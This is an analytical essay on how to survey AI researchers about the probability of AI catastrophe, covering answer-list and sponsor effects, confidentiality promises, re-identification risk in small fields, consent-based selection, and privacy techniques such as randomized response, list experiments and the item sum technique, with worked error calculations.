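In *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, Schwarz and Bienias (1987) tested whether embarrassment explained why the list of answer options affected people's answers. They asked 142 students about weekly television viewing. Some students reported on themselves, some on a close friend and some on a typical undergraduate. If embarrassment were the cause, the list should have had the largest effect when students described themselves.

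| Whose viewing | More than 10 hours, lower list | More than 10 hours, higher list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 12% | 44% | 32 points |
| A close friend's | 14% | 51% | 37 points |
| A typical undergraduate's | 13% | 71% | 58 points |

The first experiment showed the opposite pattern, as did a second experiment on beer drinking. Schwarz and Bienias conclude that respondents mainly used the list to guess. This is plausible, but the effect of the list did not differ significantly between self-reports and reports about others in either experiment.

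The list of answer options seems to influence people more when the question is harder. *Asking difficult questions* reports this result from an experiment in which 133 people estimated how often they did various activities. Schwarz and Hippler note that the list no longer affected reports of television viewing when people could refresh their memory with a program guide. People have no comparable aid for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a list of answers could have a large effect on P(doom) even in a fully anonymous survey.

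Letting people write in their own answer avoids the hints that a list of options gives. Yan reports that answers averaged 2.62 sexual partners over five years when the options stopped at "5 or more", 3.12 when people could write any number, and 5.33 when the options went up to "100 or more". Some of this difference may come from turning ranges into averages, since a person with one partner and a person with four would both tick "1–4".

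### Fourteen options below 10%

The 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave respondents 33 probabilities of existential catastrophe to choose from, ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and two were above 90%. Bensinger, whose own survey had let people write any number and had found a higher median, argued that having so many low options made low answers look normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to see 65% or 80%, but he doubted that the order mattered much.

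The television experiments support his general point, but they don't clearly show that this list lowered the median. The middle option, the 17th of 33, was 20%. If respondents took the middle option as typical, the list could have raised the answers of people who would otherwise have written 5% and lowered those of people who would have written 50%. It probably did encourage lower answers than a list in equal steps from 0% to 100%, whose middle would be 50%. It is harder to predict how the results would have differed with a blank box, and the median answer was 10%, below the middle option.

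Bensinger was probably right about the order. Schwarz and Hippler report that order effects are common when options describe different opinions but rare when they form a scale. The designers also had a reason to include small probabilities, because someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can't report this on a list that starts at 5%. Nobody appears to have tried the obvious way to settle the dispute, which is to give different lists to comparable groups of AI researchers.

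Asking people to divide a fixed total among categories may also lead them toward an even split. The 2025 Delphi panel on AI risks divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an even split would have put 20 on catastrophe. The average for catastrophe was between 16.6% and 21.5% for the four risks where it was highest. But ESPAI respondents also divided 100% among five outcomes and gave the worst only 9% on average, so a tendency to split evenly can't fully explain the panel's figures.

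### One in 20 or one in 20 million

Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect of format in 2023, a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude between estimates. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5%, or 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 million. Grace explains that the group with the lower estimates had read examples of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and had to give probabilities in the form "1 in X".

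The examples may have worked like a list of low answers, since a respondent who reads about lightning may assume that the survey team has similar numbers in mind. The odds format could also matter, because "1 in 20 million" is easier to write and understand than 0.000005%. This group received both, so it is hard to tell which had more influence.

Grace doubts that the result undermines ESPAI. She argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and she thinks it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and even if others replicate it, the lower answers need not be more reliable. She would also expect people who think about AI risk for longer to come across other unlikely events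 and lower their estimates, but ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

These are good arguments against the idea that people believe the probability is tiny but report it badly. They are less convincing if many people have no probability in mind until someone asks. The same person might then answer 5% in one format and 1 in 20 million in another, and sincerely mean both. The comparison with people who had thought more about AI risk is also uncertain, since some of them may have thought about it because they were worried.

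Letting people decline to answer could show how many have no estimate, but the wording of that option affects how many people choose it. Schwarz and Hippler report that more people claim to have no opinion when a survey offers this as an answer, and more still when it first asks whether they have thought enough about the issue. In one of their studies, everyone who said they had no opinion then answered a general opinion question. They suggest the first question had made people expect something harder. In a survey on AI risk, it could be hard to tell people who have no estimate from those who think theirs isn't good enough.

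### The survey team as an audience

A respondent alone at her computer may still think about who will read her answers. If she knows they worry about AI, she might raise her estimate to please them, or lower it because she dislikes their cause. She might also sincerely raise it because she takes the survey itself as evidence that serious people consider extinction plausible.

In 2022, Grace varied the affiliations and logos on ESPAI invitations. All the logo combinations drew response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders, which usually raise the rate to about 17%. The listed affiliations made more difference, but in no sensible pattern. Invitations listing Oxford alone did especially well, while those listing Oxford and its Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

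Grace wanted to raise the response rate, and she compared how many people replied, not what they answered. Equal response rates don't show that the sponsor had no effect on who replied. A logo might attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, which would leave the rate unchanged but raise the average estimate. She sent the invitations in small batches and adjusted them as she went, so comparing the answers from each batch now would probably reveal little.

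She offers some indirect evidence that the sponsor's reputation matters little. Respondents in 2016 gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then much less famous and AI Impacts was almost unknown. But AI changed a great deal after 2016, which could have hidden a sponsor effect. Respondents who had studied in Asia, and were perhaps less likely to recognize the team, gave a higher median than the sample as a whole. If people who knew the team were inflating their answers, one would expect this group's median to be lower, although the groups may differ for many other reasons.

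A sponsor can also influence the questions. Grace thinks the team has little incentive to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find and much of it goes to paying respondents. This is a reply to the charge of wanting a particular result, but not to Thomas Dietterich's objection to the viewpoint behind many of the questions, since a team can write one-sided questions without pressure from a funder.

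### Web forms, interviews and shows of hands

People give estimates of AI risk in settings that differ in several ways at once.

| Setting | Who can learn an individual's answer | What else may move the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web form with a personal link | The survey team | Wording, answer options, the team's known views |
| Live poll by phone in a lecture hall | Perhaps a neighbor who sees the screen | The speaker, the mood of the audience, answer options |
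| Recorded interview | The interviewer, the speaker's employer and anyone who watches | The interviewer's reactions and follow-up questions |
| Show of hands at a conference | Everyone in the room | Other people's hands, the threshold the chair chooses |

The research on interviewers probably applies only loosely to podcasts and television. Survey interviewers are usually strangers who read fixed questions and try to seem neutral, whereas a podcast host may have argued about AI risk for years. The guest also knows that her employer and thousands of other people may hear the answer. But she can explain what she means by catastrophe and give a range, which a form may not allow.

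A show of hands offers the least privacy. If the chair asks who puts the risk above 10%, a researcher who believes 15% can look around before deciding whether to raise her hand. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that the group would influence her more than it would on an anonymous form. The chair's threshold may also influence answers, as a list of options can, since asking about 10% rather than 50% suggests that 10% is an ordinary place to draw the line.

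No published study seems to have asked AI researchers the same question about catastrophe in two of these settings, or randomly varied the named sponsor and compared the estimates. The evidence on drug use and television suggests what might happen, but it can't show whether an interviewer or a sponsor's logo raises or lowers a P(doom), or by how much.

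## Promises of confidentiality and the risk of being identified in a small field

Survey teams usually promise to keep answers private because they expect this to make people reply more readily and more honestly. Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995) tested this in *Confidentiality assurances and response* by combining the results of earlier experiments. Stronger promises made no difference overall, but they improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive.

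Two large trials had different but compatible results. One tested whether a promise of confidentiality helps at all, and the other tested whether one promise works better than another. In the first, a postal trial with 25,000 participants included in the review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a promise of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by a third. In the second, Dillman, Singer and Clark sent 30,000 American households census forms with one of two prominent promises, and found no significant difference in completion rates.

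In surveys about P(doom), the answers people give matter as much as whether they respond. In a 1978 interview experiment by the survey methodologist Eleanor Singer, people who were promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of the sensitive questions about their behavior. But the promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of their answers, and it did not reduce skipping on questions about attitudes, which are closer to a question about P(doom) than questions about behavior are.

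*Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied the actual protection as well as the promise. The researchers sent 324 male Gulf War veterans a questionnaire on sexual assault, other traumas and mental health. Some forms had an identification number on the front page. Others had it only on the return envelope, which staff immediately separated from the form. The remaining veterans returned an unmarked form and a separate postcard, so the researchers knew who had replied but could not link anyone to their answers.

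Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, and the highest figure came from the numbered envelopes. If privacy made people more honest, it should have come from the unmarked forms. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that the different terms may have attracted different people rather than made the same people more candid. If an anonymous AI survey found a higher median than a confidential one, the difference could also come from who chose to respond, even if the team had assigned the terms at random.

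### When a promise sounds like a warning

A detailed promise of confidentiality can also make people less willing to take part. For *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the German town of Viernheim about a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half of the letters emphasized confidentiality and included a data protection leaflet. Among the people the team could reach, 41.9% of those without the leaflet agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those with it.

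The team then sent the questionnaire to everyone who had agreed. Of those who had received the leaflet, 12 out of 14 returned the questionnaire, compared with 16 out of 26 of the others. The overall response rates were therefore much closer than the agreement rates, at 19.0% with the leaflet and 25.8% without it, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

A smaller experiment with 48 students suggests why the leaflet discouraged people. Students who received one expected more personal and threatening questions. They also thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands, although the leaflet was meant to reassure them about this. A single sentence promising anonymity had no such effect. Hippler and colleagues argue that people assume a researcher has a reason for bringing up confidentiality, and conclude that the questions must be sensitive. They recommend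 detailed promises only for topics that people already find sensitive.

AI risk may be a sensitive topic for some people on the survey's mailing list and not for others. A long privacy statement could reassure an employee of an AI company but make an academic wonder what the survey will ask. The statement would then change who answers, even if it didn't change anyone's estimate.

People seem to respond more to possible harm than to the chance of exposure. Couper, Singer and colleagues, in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, found that information about the risk of disclosure had little effect on participation, but fewer people took part when the researchers explicitly described the possible harm. People who fear that someone will trace their answers may refuse to take part, skip questions or alter their answers, according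 to *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*.

### A spreadsheet without names

A survey team can keep its promise of confidentiality and still leave respondents exposed, because readers may recognize them from what the team publishes. *k-anonymity* measures this risk, based on traits that an outsider might already know, such as a respondent's employer and job. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of these traits that appears in it belongs to at least *k* people. If *k* is 5, a colleague who knows a respondent's employer and job can narrow her answers down to no fewer than five rows.

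Bensinger removed names from the spreadsheet of his 2021 survey and randomized the order of the respondents. He kept each person's role, two probabilities, comments and, if given, employer. Twenty-seven people named one of five employers, and the form sorted respondents into four roles: technical safety researcher, strategy researcher, both or neither. That makes 20 possible combinations of employer and role, or about 1.4 people per combination. Some people were probably the only ones in their combination, so *k*, the size of the smallest group, was probably 1.

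A reader could not necessarily name them, because most of the people invited did not answer and the reader may not know who did. But other clues can narrow the possibilities. The table shows how this could happen to an imaginary respondent at an organization where 17 people received the survey, as at MIRI. The first two counts come from the survey, and the rest are invented.

| What the reader learns | People it could be |
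|---|---|
| She received the survey | About 117 |
| Her employer | 17 |
| She does strategy research | 4 |
| Her comment mentions arms control | 2 |
| She answered 37%, a figure she has used in seminars | 1 |

None of these facts alone would identify her. An answer of 20% would have protected her better than 37%, since several colleagues might have given it. If she had been one of the thousands of authors invited to ESPAI, a reader would be less likely to have heard her use the number. A wrong guess can also do harm, since colleagues may attribute 37% to someone who never took the survey.

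People with high estimates may have been the easiest to identify. Bensinger noticed that they left many more substantive comments, which gave colleagues more to recognize them by. The 17 people who did not name an employer had a median of 35% on the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, compared with 26% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. Perhaps people with higher estimates wanted more protection, but some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI, where estimates were much higher.

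Even a large *k* doesn't protect people who all gave the same answer. *Project YOURLIFE*, a plan for a survey of young people, deals with this by withholding a result from a school if, for example, every student in a class reports drinking alcohol at weekends. If ten researchers at a company took a survey and all put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% or higher, their manager would know roughly what each of them thinks without matching anyone to a row of the data.

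### What AI company staff may fear

An AI company employee who displeases her employer may lose her job and her unvested shares, and she may also worry about her contract. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. Engadget reports that they asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, to avoid agreements that restrict employees' criticism of them, and to support an anonymous way of warning regulators and the public.

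An employee of an AI company can probably share her risk estimate without revealing a trade secret, but her reasons for it might include one. If her estimate rose after she saw tests of an unreleased model, she might give the number and leave the comment box empty. She might also be unsure whether a P(doom) of 30% counts as disparaging her employer.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A copy of the list of signatories, made by the GitHub user akrolsmir on 28 July 2026, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 (24%) are anonymous. Each anonymous entry still gives the signatory's employer, which reveals little about someone at Google but would reveal much more about someone at a start-up with 20 employees.

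The letter is a weak test of whether employees fear their employers. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies supported the letter's aim. Some people at these companies still signed anonymously. They may have worried about colleagues, future employers or strangers online, or they may just have disliked publicity.

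A larger share of signatories were anonymous in 2024 (46%), when the letter criticized the companies. Fear of employers could explain the difference, but so could chance, since only 13 people signed.

People who keep their names off the list are also not necessarily hiding a high P(doom). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the mild wording of the 2026 letter let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagreed with each other, including one at Google who thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

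It is unclear how the organizers of either letter verified the anonymous signatories. If they checked where the signatories worked, they probably know who they are, and the signatures are confidential rather than anonymous. If they didn't check, people from outside the companies could have signed. Anyone running a fully anonymous survey of AI company staff would face the same choice between knowing who the respondents are and trusting them to describe themselves accurately.

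### Making answers harder to trace

The simplest way to make respondents harder to identify is to publish less detail. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Alcohol Use* describes how survey teams remove the names of small areas from public data and merge very high values, such as large incomes, into one open-ended category. An AI survey could replace employers' names with "company" or "non-profit" and publish every estimate of 50% or more as "at least 50%".

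Merging high estimates makes the mean uncertain. Suppose five people answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 95%, an average of 38%. If readers see only "at least 50%" for the last two, they can tell that the median is 20%, but the mean could be anything from 27% to 47%. Merging also removes detail about the people whose public and private estimates are most likely to differ.

Broad categories protect people less if an outsider knows who received the survey. Murdoch and colleagues printed a code on each veteran's form for details such as his age group and branch of service, so that they could compare respondents with non-respondents without using names. They note that such a code could apply to hundreds of thousands of veterans, but they had written to only 324, so anyone with the mailing list could have narrowed it down much further. The team reduced this risk by deleting respondents' names and codes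 from its files as the replies came in. An AI survey could use similar codes for region and type of employer, but a group of 117 would require even broader categories.

Withholding comments would remove some of the best clues to respondents' identities, but comments can change what a number means. One respondent to the 2021 survey answered 50% and explained that the figure would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question. Publishing the comments in a separate list would make people harder to identify, but readers could no longer tell which estimate each comment explained.

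A team could also change each published estimate by a random amount of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. This noise would typically move the mean of 44 responses by less than one point, but the mean of only five by about 2.6. Some estimates near zero would become negative, and raising these to zero would push the average up. The noise would also do little to disguise someone who answered 95%.

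All these changes protect respondents from readers but not from the survey team. An outside organization could collect the answers and pass them on without names, which might help if respondents know the researchers personally. But this costs money, makes it harder to ask follow-up questions and requires respondents to trust the outside organization instead. Randomized response also protects respondents from whoever collects the answers, because it adds randomness to each answer before anyone else sees it.

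### Consent as a filter

A survey team can also protect respondents by asking each of them for permission to publish their answers. In Singer's experiment, there were signs that people gave better data if they signed the consent form after the interview rather than before. If the team asks for permission afterwards, respondents can answer honestly and then decide whether anyone else should see their answers.

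Asking for consent to publish after people have answered can replace an audience effect with a selection effect, because those who refuse may have different views from those who agree. Suppose 80 people answer a survey, half giving a probability below 25% and half giving 25% or more. If 90% of those with low estimates consent but only 60% of those with high ones do, the team can publish 36 low answers and 24 high ones. The share at 25% or above falls from 50% of all answers to 40% of the published ones, although nobody has changed an answer.

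The organizers of the 2026 Summit survey published only the answers of people who consented, and acknowledged that this was another source of bias besides the choice of who attended. The published median of 25% could be too low if the most worried people refused, or too high if people with low estimates refused because they feared looking complacent at a meeting about existential risk. The write-up doesn't give the number who refused.

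A team could ask separately for permission to include an answer in the totals and permission to publish it as a row in a spreadsheet. Someone who refused to have her row published might still agree to be part of the average. But this can expose her if she is the only one. Suppose 60 people have an average of 34.5%, and the 59 published rows have an average of 34%. Anyone can then calculate the missing answer:

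60 × 34.5 − 59 × 34 = 64

If several people refuse, readers can calculate only their average. The team should therefore decide in advance how many refusals it needs before it publishes both figures. Consent is also hard to take back. If someone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name later persuaded the organizers to remove her, her name would still appear in the GitHub copy.

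## How randomized response and list experiments hide individual answers

Randomized response and list experiments require less trust from respondents than removing names, deleting files or asking for consent, because respondents disguise their views before they answer. Even if the survey team knows who sent each form, it may be unable to tell what that person thinks. It can estimate only the views of the whole group, and it needs many more respondents to match the precision of a direct question.

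Both techniques are simplest with a statement that is either true or false for each respondent, such as "I put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more." The share of respondents for whom it is true also shows whether the group's median estimate is above or below 10%.

### Answering a statement or its opposite

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) starts from the idea that people should cooperate more if their answers reveal less, even to the interviewer. In Warner's design, each respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. In an online survey, a researcher could toss two coins at her desk instead:

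1. Unless both coins land on tails, she answers yes or no to the statement about 10% or more.
2. If both land on tails, she answers yes or no to the opposite statement, "I put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 10%."
3. She never tells anyone which statement she answered.

The probability of answering the original statement, *p*, is 75%. Suppose 400 researchers take part, and the statement is true for 160 of them (40%). If the coin flips come out in exactly the expected proportions, the researchers answer as follows:

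| Researchers | Answer the statement | Answer its opposite | Total yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at 10% or more | 120 say yes | 40 say no | 120 |
| 240 below 10% | 180 say no | 60 say yes | 60 |

The team sees only that 180 people, or 45%, said yes. To work back to the true share, call it π and call the share of yes answers λ. The yes answers come from people for whom the original statement is true and who answered it, and from people for whom it is false and who answered the opposite:

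λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

With these numbers, it is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 40%.

In practice, the share of yes answers varies by chance, and dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies the error. With *n* respondents, the variance of the estimate is:

λ(1 − λ) ÷ (n(2p − 1)²)

For the 400 researchers, the standard error is about 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Warner shows that the variance is π(1 − π) ÷ n from sampling plus p(1 − p) ÷ (n(2p − 1)²) from the device. Here, the coins account for about three quarters of the total. Their part stays the same however common the view is, so the technique increases the standard error proportionally more for rare views. If the statement were true for only 5% of researchers, the standard error would be 4.5 points with the coins and 1.1 with honest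 direct answers.

The estimate can be negative. If only 90 of the 400 said yes, it would be −5%. Warner considers impossible estimates unlikely in large samples, but many surveys of AI safety researchers are small. With the 44 people who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey, the standard error would be about 15 points.

The calculation also assumes that people follow the instructions. Someone who gets confused and answers at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents did this, a true share of 40% would come out as 42%, but a true share of 5% as 14%.

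### How much one answer reveals

If *p* were 50%, everyone would be equally likely to say yes and the answers would contain no information. If it were 100%, the survey would be asking a direct question. Karmakar and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*, measure the protection in between with *local differential privacy*. This limits how much a person's true answer can affect what she reports. If changing the true answer can multiply the probability of any report by at most e^ε, the procedure has a privacy budget of ε, and a smaller ε means better protection. For Warner's design with *p* above 50%:

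ε = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

With two coins, a yes is three times as likely from a researcher whose estimate is 10% or more as from one whose estimate is lower, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. A colleague who knows that the statement is true for 40% of the group would put the probability that it is true for a particular researcher at 67% if she said yes and 18% if she said no. Her answer would reveal something about her view, but she could still plausibly deny holding it. Karmakar and Ghosh write that statistical analyses typically use an ε between 0.001 and 1, which would require *p* to be at most about 73%.

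Repeating the question weakens the protection. Suppose she tosses the coins again in each of four annual surveys and says yes every time. Someone whose estimate is 10% or more is 81 times as likely to give those answers as someone with a lower estimate. She could avoid this by reusing her tosses from the first survey each year, as long as she remembers them.

Warner's design equally protects people who say yes and people who say no. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) treats this design as a special case of a more general procedure in which the two groups can have different chances of giving the misleading answer. Equal protection matters for questions about AI risk because either view could embarrass someone, depending on the audience.

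### Forced answers and birthdays

In the *forced-response* version, the randomizing device sometimes determines the answer. For example, a researcher rolls a die, says no if it shows 1, says yes if it shows 6, and otherwise answers truthfully. With a fair die, this is mathematically equivalent to Warner's design with *p* = 5/6. For the 400 researchers, the standard error would be 3.7 points and ε would be about 1.61.

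This version can protect one answer better than the other. In a 2013 survey about misleading tax returns, Höglinger and Jann gave people a 1-in-12 chance of having to say no and a 2-in-12 chance of having to say yes. Karmakar and Ghosh calculate a privacy budget of 2.30 for this survey and consider it too high. A no was ten times as likely from an honest taxpayer as from a dishonest one, whereas a yes was only 5.5 times as likely from a dishonest taxpayer as from an honest one. Few people mind others learning that they paid their taxes, so the weak protection for a no did little harm. But an AI safety researcher might not want her colleagues to know that she puts the risk of extinction below 10%. If the survey instead had people say yes when a coin landed on heads and answer truthfully otherwise, her no would reveal her view with certainty, because only someone answering truthfully can say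 no.

People told to say yes may also refuse when it isn't true. Karmakar and Ghosh cite a 1982 study by Edgell and colleagues in which 25% of the students told to say yes to a question about homosexuality did not. If a quarter of the researchers who rolled a 6 said no, the estimate would fall from 40% to about 34%.

The *crosswise model* avoids both the device and the forced answer. Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, presented it as a new alternative to randomized response and compared the techniques in an online survey on student cheating. An AI survey could show two statements together:

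- I put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more.
- My mother's birthday is in January, February or March.

Respondents say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same (both true or both false) or different. About a quarter of people have a mother born in those months, so the team can use Warner's formula with *p* at 25% and λ as the share who say "the same". The standard error and privacy budget are the same as with two coins. Neither answer is obviously the safe one, but anyone who knows the mother's birthday can work out the respondent's view. The respondent's own birthday would be a worse choice, since colleagues may know it and a well-known researcher's may be online.

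### Counting true statements

A list experiment hides an opinion among ordinary facts. The team randomly divides AI researchers into two groups and shows the control group four statements:

- I reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I have worked with robots.
- I have lived in more than one country.
- I have taught an undergraduate course.

The treatment group sees the same four statements and the one about extinction. Everyone reports how many are true for them, but not which ones. If the average count is 1.9 in the control group and 2.3 in the treatment group, the statement about extinction is true for an estimated 40% of respondents.

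*List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2022) sets out two assumptions behind this difference-in-means estimate. Adding the sensitive statement must not change people's answers to the other statements, and people must answer the sensitive one truthfully. The first assumption could fail if the list included other opinions about AI. Someone who would normally agree that "AI bias worries me" might disagree when it appears next to a statement about human extinction, because the worry now seems minor. If the other statements are all about travel and teaching, this problem is less likely, but the one about extinction stands out more.

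The average counts would also fit a 40% share if people had miscounted in ways that cancelled out. Blair and Imai's test uses the full distribution of counts to detect some of these errors. An extra statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, so apart from chance differences, the treatment group should not have more people with a count of zero than the control group. The test can provide evidence that something went wrong, but passing it doesn't prove that everyone answered truthfully.

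Some counts also reveal a respondent's view. If all five statements are true for a researcher, she must answer 5, and the team learns that she puts the risk at 10% or more. If she answers 0, the team learns that she puts it below 10%. Survey methodologists call these *ceiling* and *floor* effects. A worried researcher might answer 4 instead of 5 to hide her view, which would make the estimate too low. Someone who fears looking complacent might answer 1 instead of 0, which would make it too high. To prevent this, a list should include some statements that are usually true and some that are usually false, preferably chosen so that they are rarely all true or all false for the same person.

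### How many people the techniques require

The differences between people's counts have nothing to do with AI risk for the most part, but they add to the error. If the variance of the counts is about 1 in each group and each group has 200 people, the standard error is:

√(1 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 200) = 0.10

An estimate of 40% would therefore have a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 60%. The table compares the techniques for 400 respondents and a true share of 40%, assuming everyone answers honestly.

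| Technique | Privacy budget (ε) | Standard error, 400 people | People needed to match 400 direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | No protection | 2.4 points | 400 |
| Warner's design, p = 90% | 2.20 | 3.1 points | About 630 |
| Forced response with a fair die | 1.61 | 3.7 points | About 920 |
| Warner's design, p = 75%, or the crosswise example | 1.10 | 5.0 points | 1,650 |
| Warner's design, p = 60% | 0.41 | 12.5 points | 10,400 |
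| List experiment | Depends on the other statements | 10.0 points | About 6,700 |

If AI Impacts had run a list experiment with all 2,778 participants in the 2023 ESPAI, the standard error would have been about 3.8 percentage points. With Bensinger's 44 respondents, it would have been about 30 points, making the result almost useless.

An imprecise estimate can be better than a precise one biased by social pressure. Blair, Coppock and Moor describe the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and variance. With 400 people and a true share of 40%, the two-coin design has a smaller expected squared error than a direct question if social pressure shifts the direct estimate by more than about 4.3 percentage points. For the list experiment, the threshold is about 9.7 points. These thresholds assume that the indirect technique removes all the bias, which isn't guaranteed.

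A table in Warner's paper includes a case that seems particularly relevant to AI risk. 1,000 people are split evenly between two groups, and the same proportion of each group lies about which one they belong to when asked directly. The lies cancel out, so the direct estimate is unbiased, and the randomized design with *p* at 70% has a mean squared error 6.25 times as large as the direct estimate's. If worried researchers understate their views as often as sceptics overstate theirs, a direct question might give the right share of worried researchers even though many individual answers are wrong.

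Researchers can make a list experiment more precise by also asking a direct question. They accept every direct yes as true and use the list counts only to estimate how many of the remaining people hid a yes. Trusting a direct yes is reasonable for drug use, because few people falsely claim to have taken cocaine. It is riskier for AI extinction, because a respondent might say yes if she thinks the survey team expects it.

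*Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of randomized response about half a century after Warner proposed it, despite these possible benefits. Blair, Imai and Zhou provide methods for calculating the sample size in advance and free software for analysing the answers.

### List experiments on AI use

No published study appears to have used either technique to ask about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but researchers have used list experiments to ask about cheating with AI. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools*, Newton (2025) recruited undergraduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group of 616 students counted how many of six harmless statements were true of them. Another 640 did the same with those six statements and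 a seventh, which said that they had cheated with AI on a university assessment in the past year.

The list experiment estimated that 21.9% of students had cheated, with a standard error of 6.5 points. Only 8.9% of the students asked directly said yes, with a standard error of 1.05 points. Newton suggests that Prolific's promise of anonymity wasn't enough to make students answer the direct question honestly. This may be right, but the gap is only about two standard errors, and another 9.4% of those asked directly chose "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating." The list did not offer that option. If unsure students counted the list's statement as true, the difference in wording would explain most of the gap. A vague definition of catastrophe could cause the same problem in an AI risk survey.

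Newton tried to prevent floor and ceiling effects by giving the treatment group a combined option, "0 or 7", so that students for whom all seven statements were true could choose the same answer as those for whom none were. But 34 people in the control group had answered 0 and only one had answered 6, so almost everyone who chose "0 or 7" must have meant 0, and Newton coded them all that way. The option therefore did little to hide students who meant 0, though it hid the few who meant 7 well. This hardly matters for cheating, but it would matter for a researcher who wanted to hide a low estimate of AI risk.

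The pilot also showed that people can misunderstand the instructions. One attention check listed six statements, and only the fifth was true. Many students answered 5 instead of 1, apparently because they entered the statement's position rather than the number of true statements. Newton reworded the check and added an example before the main survey. He also recruited the two groups in alternating batches of about 100, which is weaker than randomly assigning each student.

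Newton cites a similar study in Vietnam by Nguyen and Goto (2024), in which 9.6% of students admitted to cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, compared with an estimated 23.7% in a list experiment.

A larger experiment found a much smaller difference. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific in July 2026. They asked 504 participants, chosen at random, directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 took part in a *double-list experiment*, in which each person saw two lists of three harmless statements, with the statement about AI added to one of the lists. Each person therefore contributed to both the treatment and control data, which makes the estimate more precise.

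| Method | People | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| Double-list experiment | 1,996 | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |

The difference was not statistically significant. The list experiment had the wider interval, even with two lists and about four times as many people. The team used two pilots to choose the harmless statements and required people to complete a practice count correctly. Only about 5% of control answers were at the maximum, and Blair and Imai's test found no sign that the extra statement had changed other answers. People may not have been embarrassed about using AI, since the statement also covered permitted use. They may also have forgotten occasional use from years before, which no privacy technique can correct.

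List experiments have also been used to study AI models. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked three language models how many statements they agreed with. The four basic statements were two obvious facts and two obvious falsehoods, such as "The Earth is flat". Adding a statement that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified raised the average count for all three models, while adding "The Sun rises in the West" did not. Chupilkin interprets the higher counts as hidden approval. But the basic count is predictably 2, so an answer of 3 almost certainly reveals agreement with the added statement. The list therefore conceals very little, and the results may simply show that the models respond differently to different question formats. A survey of AI researchers could still add an obviously false statement to check whether people report higher numbers just because a list is longer.

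### Asking for the probability itself

A yes-or-no question about whether the risk exceeds 10% can't distinguish a P(doom) of 12% from one of 90%. The *item sum technique* extends the list experiment to numbers. The control group reports only a harmless number, such as the percentage of last week's working time they spent in meetings. The treatment group adds its estimate of the probability of extinction to that number and reports only the total. A researcher who spent 20% of her time in meetings and puts the risk at 15% reports 35. If the average is 30 in the control group and 46 in the treatment group, the mean estimate of the risk is 16%.

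With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points for both numbers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 if all 400 gave their probability directly. This assumes that worried people don't spend more or less time in meetings than others. The harmless number should be one that colleagues can't look up, because otherwise they could subtract it from the total and learn the person's probability.

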